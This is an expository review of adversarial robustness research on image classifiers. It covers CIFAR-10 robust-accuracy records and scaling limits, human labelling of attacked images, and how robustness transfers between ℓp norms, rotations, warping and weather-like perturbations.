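In the digit studies, the human label often changed inside the ball, but those balls were large for their dataset. For photographs, researchers usually choose much smaller radii and assume that changes this small can't alter what the image shows. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) even treats human vision as proof that accurate and robust classifiers are possible, on the grounds that people supply the labels and small perturbations don't affect what they see. Researchers have tested this assumption most directly by showing people the images from successful attacks on very robust networks.

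### The CIFAR-10 record and its ceiling

The 2024 network by Bartoldson and colleagues still holds the CIFAR-10 record of 73.71%. Croce and colleagues' RobustBench table lists MeanSparse second, with 73.10%. MeanSparse flattens small variations in a trained network's internal features. As late as July 2026, Bunzel named MeanSparse the most robust, but used its AutoAttack score of 75.28% instead of the lower figure from the attack adapted to it.

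*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) reports a higher figure, 76.4%, which is not on the leaderboard. Wang gave Bartoldson's network a new final stage that compares an image's features with typical features of each class. The test used a quarter of the test images and a purpose-built attack, under which the original network scored 74.1%. Wang acknowledges that the new stage deprives ordinary attacks of useful gradients, so other researchers need to test the 2.3-point gain with their own attacks.

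Bartoldson and colleagues wanted to know why progress had become so slow. They fitted scaling laws, which are formulas that predict a network's loss from the resources spent on training it. Their data came from eight sizes of network, with 6 to 316 million parameters, trained on 5 to 100 million synthetic images. One of the formulas is

$$L=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B'}{D^{\beta}}+E'$$

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other quantities come from the fit. B′ and E′ also depend on how closely the synthetic images resemble real ones. As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero and leave E′, the loss that no amount of scale removes. Even with an unlimited supply of perfect synthetic images, the remaining loss corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 90%. Getting there would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, roughly a billion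 times what the record network needed.

To find out what made up the last 10%, they looked at the 2,629 of 10,000 test images that the network mislabelled under AutoAttack. Three members of the team and OpenAI's GPT-4 assigned each attacked image to one of the ten classes and rated their confidence as high or low. The three people then labelled the unattacked versions. An attacked image counted as valid if two of the four labellers chose the original class, or if one person chose it with high confidence. By this rule, 1,902 images were valid and 727 were invalid.

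For 39% of the invalid images, or about 284, most people chose the same wrong class as the network. Bartoldson and colleagues call these images "deceptive" because they clearly show an object of the wrong class, and call the rest "ambiguous" because they show no clear object. So human labels do not always stay fixed at 8/255. For about 7% of the test set, the ball seems to contain an image that people no longer recognise as the original class, and for about 3% it seems to contain one that most people assign to one particular other class.

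Bartoldson and colleagues used the same labels to estimate how well people would do on the benchmark. On average, a person labelled about 1,675 of the 2,629 attacked images correctly. They then added the 7,371 images on which every attack had failed, assuming that people would label all of them correctly. They also rescored the network without the invalid images.

| | All 10,000 images | 9,273 images, invalid ones removed |
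|---|---|---|
| Record network | 73.71% | 79.49% |
| Average person, assumed right on the network's 7,371 | 90.46% | 96.46% |

The rescored figure is 7,371 divided by 9,273. Nearly six points of the network's apparent shortfall therefore come from images that people could not label correctly either.

Some of those images were probably hard to label before the attack. The network labels 93.68% of unaltered test images correctly, so 632 of its 2,629 failures occur without any attack, and AutoAttack normally leaves such images unchanged. People's accuracy was also 25% lower on the attacked images than on the clean versions. Their clean accuracy was therefore 85% to 89%, depending on whether the 25% is a ratio or a difference in percentage points. At that rate, a person would make 300 to 400 errors on the clean versions, compared with about 950 on the attacked ones. Bartoldson and colleagues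 attribute the whole 10% human shortfall to invalid images, but a third or more of it may just reflect the difficulty of recognising objects in pictures 32 pixels wide.

Other features of the study may have lowered the number of invalid images. One confident labeller could make an image valid even if the other two saw something else. The attack was also designed to fool a network, and one designed to change people's labels would presumably have changed more of them. With only three labellers, all from the research team, the count of 727 is best read as a rough estimate.

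The close match between the two ceilings, about 90% from the scaling law and 90.46% from the human study, is partly luck. Bartoldson and colleagues regard it as support for both, but the scaling law extrapolates across about nine orders of magnitude in computation, and the human figure includes errors that the attack did not cause. If training removed every failure except those where the picture really has become something else, the ceilings would coincide, and that would be good evidence that robust networks approach human labels. But training need not stop at the human ceiling, since an MNIST network already scores above what the human labels allow.

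The study also leaves out the images that matter most to critics of norm balls. The network's label changed on every attacked image that people labelled, so none of these images can reveal an invariance error. On the deceptive ones, the network's label even matches the one most people chose, though the benchmark records a failure. Invariance errors would lie in the balls around the other 7,371 images, where the network's label stayed the same. The figure of 90.46% rests on the assumption that people's labels would stay the same there too, but the study didn't ask people to label any images from those balls.

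Labelling the final attacked versions of those 7,371 images would help only a little, because AutoAttack looks for changes that alter the network's answer. A better test would search the balls for changes that alter human labels, perhaps by attacking a different robust network, and then check whether the record network's answer also changes. For now, the CIFAR-10 evidence shows that some failures are unfairly counted against robust networks, but it gives no upper bound on how often these networks keep the same answer when the class has really changed.

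If 7% of the balls contain an invalid image, a classifier that always gave the human label could score at most about 93%. The CIFAR-10 record is almost 20 points below that, so higher scores can still reflect better agreement with people, at least up to that limit.

Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, provides a small piece of evidence from CIFAR-100 that human labels can change inside the ball. Fort attacked a defence that combines predictions from many layers of a network. Two of the resulting images, both within 8/255 of the originals, also misled a lecture audience, who took a house for a road and the sea for a mountain. The audience chose from a short list of classes, and two hand-picked images don't show how common such cases are. The note is mainly about a mistake in other researchers' attack on the same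 defence. That attack ran for up to 20 rounds, each starting from the previous round's output instead of the original image, so the changes could add up to 160/255. A claim that a label changes inside the ball therefore requires a check that the attack stayed within it.

### What robust networks can do to human perception

ImageNet photographs are larger and easier to recognise, and the main study of them used many more people. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) used a conventional ResNet-50 and three others adversarially trained with ℓ2 radii of 1, 3 and 10. For each network, they computed two kinds of perturbation, one to move an image away from its class and one to move it toward a chosen class. The 119 participants, recruited online, saw images for 200 milliseconds each and then picked one of nine classes, such as dog,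 bird or crab.

Perturbations from the conventional network had almost no effect on people, even at an ℓ2 size of 30. At the same size, perturbations from the network trained at radius 3 made people stop choosing the original class about 90% of the time. When these perturbations were aimed at a particular class, people chose that class about 60% of the time, compared with 11% for random guessing. Blending the photograph with a real picture of the target class had no effect at these sizes. People also still recognised the object under random perturbations of size up to 30, so the effect depends on the direction of the change.

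The short exposure doesn't explain the result, because viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds made little difference. The list of answers is more of a concern, because participants couldn't say "none of these", so some of the 90% may have been guessing at an image in which they no longer saw any class. The 60% figure is harder to explain by guessing, because the participants' choices matched a target the researchers had set in advance.

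The budget was large by the standards of adversarial training. A perturbation of size 30, spread evenly over all the pixel values of an ImageNet input, changes each value by about 20/255.

| ℓ2 distance from a photograph | What it corresponds to |
|---|---|
| 3 | A common ℓ2 training radius on ImageNet |
| 6.1 | The farthest corner of the usual ℓ∞ ball, 4/255 |
| 9 | The size at which people began to choose the target class more than 10% of the time |
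| 30 | The largest size in the main comparisons |
| about 130 | The typical distance between two ImageNet photographs |

The 90% figure therefore comes from a distance ten times the training radius and about five times the reach of the usual ℓ∞ ball. Even the modest effect at a distance of 9 lies outside both balls. Gaziv and colleagues show that people's labels are much less stable than researchers had assumed, but not that they often change inside the balls used to train ImageNet networks. Human labels are less secure on CIFAR-10, where the usual radius lets each pixel value change twice as much and the pictures contain far less detail.

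This result can support either side of the wider debate. Supporters of the feature account can point out that the robust networks were trained without human responses, yet learning to ignore perturbations of size 3 made their weaknesses at size 30 resemble people's. A perturbation that turns a dog into a convincing crab must contain something that people recognise as crab-like. Conventional networks produced no such perturbations, which suggests that robust training moves a network toward features that people use, even well beyond the training radius.

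Critics of norm balls can point to the same images. A network that withstood every perturbation of size 30 would have to keep labeling an image "dog" when most people see a crab. The more sensitive a robust network is to changes that matter to people, the more often attacks on it produce images whose original label is no longer valid, and the less meaningful its robust accuracy is at large radii.

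I would not call the two claims contradictory, and the strengths of the perturbations help to show how they fit together.

A perturbation had to be about twice as strong to disturb people as much as it disturbed a second network with the same training. At sizes in between, the network's answer has often changed while people's answers have not, so its typical fault in these directions is still a sensitivity error. Training at a larger radius did not consistently narrow the gap. Perturbations from the network trained at radius 3 disrupted people's answers more than those from the networks trained at radius 1 or 10. Gaziv and colleagues tested only perturbations generated using networks, so their data would not show changes that people notice but that don't affect the networks.

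### Weaker effects from ordinary networks

Earlier experiments found that perturbations computed from conventional networks can influence people without changing the human label. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, computed perturbations that fooled ten ImageNet networks at once. They put a blurring layer in front of each network to imitate the eye, which sees less detail away from the centre of gaze. The perturbations had an ℓ∞ size of 32/255, eight times the usual ImageNet radius. The 38 participants saw each image for about 63 to 71 milliseconds, followed by flashes of high-contrast noise, and chose between two classes such as cat and dog.

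People made more errors on these images than on unaltered ones or on images with the same perturbation turned upside down. The second comparison suggests that the effect wasn't just due to poorer image quality. In another test, neither answer was correct. For example, participants might have to choose between cat and dog for an image of an aeroplane perturbed toward "dog". They chose the target class more often than chance. But Elsayed and colleagues say that people with no time limit generally still see the original class, so the perturbations fooled hurried viewers without changing the human label.

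In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) removed the time limit and used perturbations of 2/255 to 16/255. Participants saw two versions of the same picture side by side and had to say, for instance, which of two omelettes looked more like a cat. At 2/255, they chose the version perturbed toward the class in the question 52% of the time, where chance is 50%. A network that was not used to make the perturbations chose that version 85.3% of the time. The human bias was tiny but statistically reliable, and it grew with the size of the perturbation.

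In experiments by Veerabadran and colleagues, people classifying single images made few errors even at 16/255, twice the usual CIFAR-10 radius. This is the best evidence that perturbations made with conventional networks do not change human labels at ordinary sizes. The experiments also found that the perturbations bias people's choices toward the adversarial class, which fits the earlier finding that people can guess a computer's labels for adversarial images better than chance.

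Forced choices can also exaggerate agreement between people and networks. In 2020, *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* reported that this agreement was weak and depended on which answers the experimenters offered. Participants seemed to make educated guesses from superficial features such as colour, and agreement fell to near chance once the researchers controlled for this. The criticism applies most clearly to Fort's lecture audience. It is less damaging to Gaziv and colleagues, whose participants hardly responded to perturbations from conventional networks even though they had the same nine options.

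People can also notice a perturbation without changing the label they give the image, as when someone sees odd speckles on a picture of a horse and still calls it a horse. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) found that, at 8/255, people could tell more than 80% of the time that an image had been altered, but this does not mean that they would have labeled it differently.

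### Why well-separated classes do not settle the matter

The strongest evidence that the usual radii are safe is that images of different classes are much farther apart than the usual perturbations can reach. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* found this in four image datasets. In CIFAR-10, the minimum distance between images of different classes is 0.212, more than three times the distance at which two balls of radius 8/255 touch (16/255, or about 0.063). No input therefore lies in the balls of two training images with different labels.

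The paper goes on to prove that a classifier can be both accurate and robust on data like this. In a simple version of the argument, the classifier gives each input the class of the nearest data point. Suppose that points of different classes are always at least 2r apart, and take a point x of class y. If x′ is within r of x, its distance to class y is at most r. Its distance to any other class c is at least 2r − r, so

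$$\mathrm{dist}(x',\,\text{class }y)\;\le\; r\;\le\;\mathrm{dist}(x',\,\text{class }c)$$

and, apart from ties, the classifier answers y throughout the ball. For CIFAR-10's training images, r could be as large as 0.106, or 27/255.

This need not contradict Bartoldson and colleagues' conclusion that perfect robustness is impossible. Their scaling laws describe what current training methods can reach, and *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* warns that a robust classifier can exist without being learnable from data. The proof also only requires the classifier to keep the original label. A deceptive image that began as a horse, but that most people now assign to another class, is within 0.031 of the original horse. If the test images are as well separated as the training images, it is also at least 0.18 from any image of another class. The nearest-point classifier would then call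 it a horse, which would count as robust even though it is an invariance error.

As the altered digits showed, the gap between a dataset's classes doesn't show where people's labels change. The human label must change somewhere on a straight line between the two closest CIFAR-10 images of different classes. The label at the midpoint can't match both ends, so it changes within 0.106 of at least one of the two images. The gap between classes therefore sets a maximum distance to the human boundary, but no minimum. On ImageNet, two photographs are typically about 130 apart, yet a well-chosen change of 30 is usually enough to alter what people report.

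### Neighbourhoods of sentences

Text classifiers raise the same problem. Researchers usually let an attacker replace words with near-synonyms, and they set a minimum similarity score that serves as the radius. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, examined two leading attacks and found that the substitutions often changed the meaning and that 38% introduced grammatical errors. When they tightened the limits to match human judgements, the attacks' success rate fell by more than 70 percentage points. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, surveyed 378 people and concluded that existing attacks are impractical where people read the text. Neither result directly measures how often human labels change, because a film review can lose its grammar and some of its meaning and still be plainly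 negative.

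## Does robustness to one kind of perturbation carry over to others?

People ignore many changes that lie far outside any norm ball. A photograph of a dog still shows a dog after someone tilts it, warms its colours or adds light snow. A classifier that labelled pictures as people do would keep its answer under these changes, even those missing from its training. If norm-bounded training brings networks closer to human labels in general, as the feature account holds, it should give them some of this stability under changes they were not trained on.

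When a robust network is tested on a new kind of perturbation, failure is easier to interpret than success. If it changes its answer when an image of a dog is tilted, it has made a sensitivity error. But a network may withstand a new kind of noise only because the noise stayed inside the norm ball it was trained on. Transfer between two families of perturbations therefore tells us little until we know how much they overlap.

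### What an attacker may change

Each perturbation family has its own rule for altering the picture and its own measure of size.

| Family | What the attacker chooses | What the size limit restricts |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1, ℓ2 or ℓ∞ noise | A separate change to every pixel value | The norm of the whole change |
| Rotation and translation | One angle and one shift for the whole picture | Degrees and pixels |
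| Elastic warping | A small displacement at each point | The largest displacement |
| Recolouring | One colour map for the whole picture | How far any colour may move |
| JPEG | Changes to the frequencies that a compressed file stores | The largest change to any frequency |
| Fog, snow | The settings of a program that draws the weather | The strength of the effect |
| Gabor noise | The direction and width of faint striped patterns | The strength of the patterns |

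In elastic warping, the attacker shifts the image's pixels but smooths the shifts, so neighbouring pixels move together and the picture bends instead of breaking up. Adversarial fog and snow differ from ordinary corruptions such as random blur because an attacker tunes them to mislead a particular network. Optimised snowflakes can be fainter than random ones and still cause more errors.

Different kinds of perturbation have no common unit of size. A change of 8/255 per pixel is neither larger nor smaller than a rotation of 10°, so any comparison between kinds depends on how the researchers match their sizes.

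### Rotations and shifts

Rotation and translation give the cleanest test of whether robustness carries over, because rotated or shifted images rarely fall inside the norm balls. The slightly rotated and shifted photographs that Sharif and colleagues described were at least nine times as far from their originals as the farthest corner of the usual ℓ∞ ball.

In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) allowed rotations of up to 30° and shifts of up to about 10% of the image's width and height, or three pixels on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Each perturbation is set by only three numbers, the angle and the horizontal and vertical shifts, so they could try 775 combinations on every test image. The table gives accuracy under the worst combination for each image.

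| Network | Unaltered | Worst shift | Worst rotation | Worst combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, conventional | 99.31% | 89.80% | 70.98% | 26.02% |
| MNIST, ℓ∞-trained | 98.65% | 34.13% | 72.03% | 1.20% |
| CIFAR-10, conventional | 92.62% | 66.17% | 24.71% | 2.80% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞-trained | 80.21% | 59.02% | 20.98% | 6.02% |

On CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ training made almost no difference to robustness to shifts and rotations. The ℓ∞-trained network kept 74% of its ordinary accuracy under the worst shift and 26% under the worst rotation, compared with 71% and 27% for the conventional network. On MNIST, ℓ∞ training substantially reduced robustness, and nearly all of the loss was under shifts.

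Most of the transformed pictures must still contain enough information to identify the class, because accuracy under the worst combination of transformations rose to about 98% on MNIST and 71% on CIFAR-10 when Engstrom and colleagues trained networks on the worst of ten random transformations of each image. The conventional CIFAR-10 network remained vulnerable even when a black border was added so that nothing was cut off.

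Robustness to rotations and shifts does not carry over to norm-bounded perturbations either. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) trained a CIFAR-10 network against rotations and shifts, and its accuracy under ℓ∞ perturbations of 4/255 was 0.0%.

### From one norm to another

Robustness carries over more readily between norms, but the sets of allowed perturbations also overlap more. Any norm ball contains a smaller ball of every other norm. For instance, an ℓ1 ball of radius r in d dimensions contains the ℓ∞ ball of radius r/d, because d changes of size r/d add up to r.

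Tramèr and Boneh tested MNIST networks at radii of 0.3 for ℓ∞, 2 for ℓ2 and 10 for ℓ1, and CIFAR-10 networks at 4/255 for ℓ∞ and 2000/255 (about 7.8) for ℓ1. The "covered" column below, calculated from those radii, gives the radius of the largest ball of the tested norm that fits inside the training ball, as a share of the tested radius.

| Trained on → tested on | Covered | Robust accuracy | Conventional network |
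|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ2 → ℓ∞ | 24% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| MNIST, ℓ2 → ℓ1 | 20% | 68.0% | 12.4% |
| MNIST, ℓ1 → ℓ2 | 18% | 50.6% | 8.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ1 → ℓ∞ | 16% | 53.4% | 0.0% |
| MNIST, ℓ∞ → ℓ2 | 15% | 11.3% | 8.5% |
| MNIST, ℓ1 → ℓ∞ | 4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| MNIST, ℓ∞ → ℓ1 | 3% | 12.1% | 12.4% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ → ℓ1 | 0.2% | 16.4% | 0.0% |

In all three cases where robust accuracy is above 50%, the training ball covers at least 16% of the tested radius. Where it covers less than 5%, robustness hardly carries over on MNIST and only weakly on CIFAR-10. But the first row shows that overlap isn't enough for robustness to carry over. That row also involves the ℓ∞ radius at which people changed their label for about a quarter of the hand-edited digits, so some of the classifier's failures there may not be disagreements with people.

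The ℓ∞-trained MNIST network shows how robustness can be limited to one norm. Tramèr and Boneh found filters in its first layer that respond only when a pixel is brighter than 0.3 or 0.7. An attacker who can change each pixel by at most 0.3 never moves a black or white pixel across a threshold, but an ℓ1 or ℓ2 attacker does so by changing a few pixels by much more.

The same thresholds can also make the failure hard to detect. The gradient is zero below a threshold, which hinders attacks that follow gradients. The network kept 66.9% accuracy against a gradient-based ℓ1 attack, but only 15.0% against one that doesn't use gradients. Robustness that appears to carry over to a new family of perturbations may therefore only reflect a weak attack.

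### Attacks the network has not met

Two studies cover more families of perturbation, using larger photographs from a 100-class subset of ImageNet. In *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) tested ResNet-50 networks against ℓ∞, ℓ2, ℓ1, JPEG and elastic attacks at six or seven sizes each. Training against strong elastic warping generally improved accuracy under strong warping but lowered it under every other attack. Compared with ℓ∞ training, ℓ2 training gave slightly less robustness to ℓ∞ attacks and more to all the others.

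The same group then added fog, snow and Gabor noise in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019). To compare attacks that have no common unit, they measured each against the best result that adversarial training on the same attack can achieve. A model M's score against attack A, over six sizes ε₁ to ε₆, is

$$\mathrm{UAR}(A)=100\times\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{Acc}(A,\varepsilon_k,M)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{ATA}(A,\varepsilon_k)}$$

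where Acc is the model's accuracy under the attack and ATA is the best accuracy of networks trained against it. A score near 100 means that the model does as well as if it had trained on that attack. The last column below averages the scores for six attacks that none of these networks trained on: ℓ1, elastic, JPEG, fog, snow and Gabor. Training sizes are in brightness levels out of 255.

| Training | Unaltered images | ℓ∞ score | ℓ2 score | Mean of six unforeseen attacks |
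|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 86.7% | 7.3 | 17.2 | 14.0 |
| ℓ∞, 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 73.6 | 42.3 |
| ℓ∞, 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 60.0 | 37.5 |
| ℓ∞, 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 41.9 | 31.8 |
| ℓ2, 2400 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 88.5 | 50.7 |

Robustness from norm-bounded training transfers here. The ℓ2-trained network's mean score is more than three times the conventional network's, but well below the scores above 80 that networks reach on attacks they trained against.

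As the ℓ∞ training radius grows from 4 to 32, the ℓ∞ score rises from 72.1 to 88.1 while the mean score for unforeseen attacks falls by about ten points. Kang and colleagues take this as a sign that the networks fit ℓ∞ perturbations at the expense of others. But the networks also get worse at classifying unaltered photographs, which explains part of the decline. If the mean had fallen only in proportion to accuracy on those photographs, it would have dropped to 35.7, so more than half of the decline may not come from fitting ℓ∞ perturbations. Beyond a moderate radius, a higher ℓ∞ score no longer predicts better robustness to other attacks.

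The mean also includes some perturbations similar to those used in training. The ℓ1 and ℓ2 balls overlap, and the JPEG attack is an ℓ∞ attack on frequencies. Converting pixels to frequencies preserves ℓ2 distances, apart from some rescaling, so a small JPEG perturbation is also a small ℓ2 perturbation. Overlap even explains part of the ℓ2-trained network's ℓ∞ score, because an ℓ2 ball of radius 2400 in these units contains the ℓ∞ ball of radius 6.2, which covers three of the six perturbation sizes in the ℓ∞ test.

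Overlap can't account for the whole gain, though. Even if the ℓ2-trained network scored 100 on both ℓ1 and JPEG, its other four scores would have to average 26 to produce a mean of 50.7, whereas the conventional network's other four can average at most 21. Kang and colleagues report that ℓ2 training substantially improved the scores for elastic warping, snow and Gabor noise, but not for fog.

Other training methods can produce some of this transfer with almost no norm-bounded robustness. AugMix trains a network on random mixtures of simple image edits, without adversarial examples. It raised a ResNet-50's mean score from 13.2 to 23.2 and its snow score from 11.9 to 24.7, while the ℓ∞ score rose only from 2.7 to 6.1.

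These scores are a less certain measure of agreement with people. Kang and colleagues define an unforeseen attack as one that leaves the true label unchanged, but they increased the attack size until accuracy fell below 25% or the images began to confuse people. They did not have people label the attacked images. At the largest sizes, some apparent failures to transfer may come from images that no longer show their original class.

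### How two kinds of robustness can conflict

Tramèr and Boneh proved that, for some data, robustness to one family rules out robustness to another. They used a task that Tsipras and colleagues had introduced. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each input has one strong feature and d weak ones:

$$x_0=\begin{cases}+y&\text{with probability }p_0\\-y&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad x_1,\dots,x_d\sim\mathcal N(y\eta,\,1),\qquad \eta=\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt d}$$

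If d = 10,000 and α = 3, then η = 0.03. Each weak feature is nearly useless alone, but their sum averages 300 in the direction of the label, with a standard deviation of 100, so its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time. An ℓ1 attacker with a budget of 2 can move that sum by at most 2. An ℓ∞ attacker who shifts every weak feature by 0.06 against the label moves the sum by 600, so that it averages 300 in the wrong direction.

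The strong feature has the opposite weakness. It is always +1 or −1, so a shift of 0.06 can't change its sign, but an ℓ1 attacker can use the whole budget of 2 to reverse it. A classifier can resist the ℓ∞ attack by using the strong feature or the ℓ1 attack by using the weak ones.

No clever combination avoids the choice. Let p₊₋ be the probability that a classifier answers +1 when the strong feature comes from class +1 and the weak ones from class −1, and let p₋₊ be the probability that it answers +1 in the reverse case. An ℓ∞ attack on an input from class +1 produces the first mixture, and so does an ℓ1 attack on an input from class −1. The classifier's accuracies under the two attacks are therefore

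$$A_\infty=\tfrac12\,(1+p_{+-}-p_{-+}),\qquad A_1=\tfrac12\,(1+p_{-+}-p_{+-})$$

and they always add up to 1. Averaged over the two attacks, no classifier does better than guessing.

Tramèr and Boneh proved a similar result for ℓ∞ noise and small shifts. They arranged the features in a grid and let the spatial attacker move the strong feature to any of N positions. A shift of up to three pixels in each direction gives 49 positions. A classifier that relies on the strong feature can no longer reliably locate it, and one that ignores it must rely on the weak features, which ℓ∞ noise can reverse. The average error is at least ½ minus a term that shrinks like 1/√N. This fits the MNIST result, where ℓ∞ training left networks much more vulnerable to shifts.

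The theorem doesn't show that the conflict is unavoidable in photographs. In the toy task, the same mixed input needs the label +1 if one attack produced it and −1 if the other did. Any labeller would get one of these cases wrong, so the two attacks can't both preserve the human label. But people recognise a dog in a photograph both under faint noise and after a small rotation, so one labeller can handle both. Tramèr and Boneh suggest that real networks run into the conflict because they learn superficial patterns that behave like the toy features. If they are right, a conflict between families of perturbations that don't change the human label is a sign that a network relies on different evidence from people.

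### Training on several families at once

One remedy is to train on every family of perturbations. For each image, Tramèr and Boneh ran an attack from each family and trained on either the most damaging result or all of them. On CIFAR-10, their best network for ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks classified 61.1% of images correctly under the worse of the two. Networks trained separately reached 71.0% on ℓ∞ and 66.2% on ℓ1, so a single network that matched both would reach at most 66.2%. For ℓ∞ noise with rotations and shifts, the joint network reached 65.7%, compared with a maximum of 71.0% by the same reasoning. On MNIST, the network trained on all three norms reached only 52.4%, partly because it also learned thresholds that blocked the gradients during training.

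Robustness to two kinds of perturbation also doesn't guarantee robustness to a mixture of them. Tramèr and Boneh let the attacker combine part of the allowed rotation and shift with the remaining fraction of the ℓ∞ budget. The joint network's accuracy fell from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10, and from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST. People who can read a digit under either change at full strength would presumably have little trouble when both are applied more weakly.

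Later methods mostly change how training is divided among the families of perturbation. In *Generalist++*, Wang, Mo and colleagues (2025) write that earlier remedies include picking a norm at random and choosing attack steps by steepest ascent across the norms. Their method trains a separate copy of the network for each norm, periodically averages the copies' parameters, and restarts every copy from the average. They still describe a trade-off in which gains against ℓ∞ attacks typically reduce robustness to ℓ2 attacks.

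It is hard to predict which kinds of attack a classifier should train on to become robust to others. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) reports that training on Gabor noise improved robustness to norm-bounded and elastic attacks, and that ℓ1 training helped with geometric and weather-like changes. Training on JPEG attacks reduced robustness to other attacks the most. People ignore modest recolouring as easily as faint noise, but *TaFD* (2026) reports that defending a classifier against recolouring conflicts with defending it against norm-bounded noise. It analyses the conflict through the gradients of the loss and proposes separating the two threats by frequency.

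### What two norms guarantee about the rest

In one case, robustness carries over because of geometry alone. In *Provable robustness against all adversarial ℓp-perturbations for p≥1*, Croce and Hein (2019) asked what robustness to both ℓ1 and ℓ∞ perturbations implies for the norms in between.

A linear classifier has a flat boundary. If neither ball crosses it, both lie on the same side, and so does every point on a straight line between them. The classifier is therefore robust throughout the convex hull, which is the smallest shape without dents that contains both balls. The largest ℓp ball inside the hull has radius

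$$r_p=\frac{\varepsilon_1}{\big(\varepsilon_1/\varepsilon_\infty-a+a^q\big)^{1/q}},\qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1$$

where a is the fractional part of ε₁/ε∞. The formula applies when neither ball contains the other. For the ℓ2 norm, it gives almost exactly the geometric mean √(ε₁ε∞).

A CIFAR-10 classifier that is robust within an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 and an ℓ1 radius of 12 is also robust within an ℓ2 radius of 0.22, because the two balls together contain that ℓ2 ball. If its decision boundary were flat, the guarantee would extend to the balls' convex hull, which contains an ℓ2 ball of radius 0.61, more than the usual test radius of 0.5. A neural network's boundary is not flat, so the larger guarantee holds only where the network behaves linearly. The survey *Opportunities and Challenges in Deep Learning Adversarial Robustness* (2020) describes a training method that pushes both the decision boundary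 and the edges of the surrounding linear region away from each training image.

Croce and Hein (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single ℓp-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning*, used the same geometry to justify training on only the two extreme norms, ℓ1 and ℓ∞. This shortcut is useful to engineers, but the geometry behind it weakens the case for treating transfer between norms as a sign of human-like vision, because a linear classifier that tells 3s from 7s by a weighted sum of pixels would gain the same ℓ2 guarantee.

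### More networks, more norms and more sizes

*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) covers far more networks than the earlier studies. The researchers fine-tuned 40 pretrained networks against ℓ∞ perturbations of 4/255 on six small datasets, with two loss functions and three training protocols. They tested all 1,440 resulting networks on 12 norm-bounded attacks (four in each of three norms) and 11 common corruptions. On two datasets, one of everyday objects and one of aerial photographs, the best networks were more than 80% accurate in every test condition.

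Under the most thorough training protocol, the average rank correlation between test conditions was 0.795, so networks that did well in one condition tended to do well in the others. Rankings don't measure how much robustness carries over, and a generally better network would rank higher in all five conditions, one of which is accuracy on unaltered images. The unfamiliar attacks also stay close to the training ball. On a 224 × 224 picture, an ℓ2 perturbation of size 2, spread evenly, changes each value by 1.3/255. An ℓ1 attack with the study's budget of 75 can change nearly 4,800 values by 4/255 without leaving the training ball. None of the attacks rotates, warps or recolours the picture.

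A network trained to be robust under one norm can be much less accurate under another. Talluri tested ten CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench under several norms and found that accuracy was on average 23.5 points lower under the most damaging norm than under ℓ∞. The abstract gives 23.5 points as the gap between average and worst-case robustness, but in the results that gap is 11.2 points. ℓ1 attacks did the most damage to all four networks whose profiles Talluri shows. The coverage figures would suggest this, since the largest ℓ1 ball inside an ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255 has a radius of only 0.03. Talluri's ℓ1 attacks had sizes from 1 to 10, and different sizes would have given a different gap.

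Talluri also cites MultiRobustBench, a 2023 benchmark that tested 16 models against nine attacks at 20 strengths. Under the worst attack, the models did worse than random guessing, even where average robustness had improved.

Networks can be specialised to the perturbation size they were trained on, even within a single family of perturbations. In *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, Hou and Liu (2026) trained CIFAR-10 networks at different ℓ∞ radii and tested each at all of them. A ResNet-18 trained at 1/255 had 86.8% robust accuracy at 1/255 and 20.5% at 8/255. One trained at 8/255 had 80.3% at 1/255 and 43.1% at 8/255. The conventional network had 57.9% at 1/255 and 0.0% at 8/255, so training at 1/255 gave some protection at 8/255, though much less than training at 8/255 did.

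Hou and Liu built a single network that performs nearly as well as the best specialised network for most perturbation sizes on CIFAR-10, but it receives the perturbation size as an extra input and adjusts its internal features to match. People can recognise a horse under different amounts of faint noise without being told how much there is.

### Human-like invariance or overlapping balls?

Overlap between the perturbation sets explains much of the transfer between norms. It doesn't explain why training on ℓ2 noise helps against elastic warping and snow, or why training at 1/255 helps at 8/255. The feature account could explain both, since a network that has stopped using non-robust features should be harder to fool with any attack that relies on them. Dropping those features would also bring the network closer to labeling as humans do.

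The same reasoning suggests that the benefit should not extend to rotation, translation and fog. These change the large-scale layout or contrast of a picture, and a network can stop depending on faint patterns without learning that a tilted dog is still a dog. Norm-bounded training has improved robustness to these changes little or not at all, or has reduced it. The training seems to give networks one of the invariances that people have, a tolerance of faint patterns, rather than a general ability to recognise what a picture shows.

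A better test would measure robustness to each unfamiliar attack using only images that lie well outside the norm ball used in training and that people still give the original label. None of these studies applied both restrictions, so it is still uncertain how much of the transferred robustness reflects human-like labeling, even for snow and warping.

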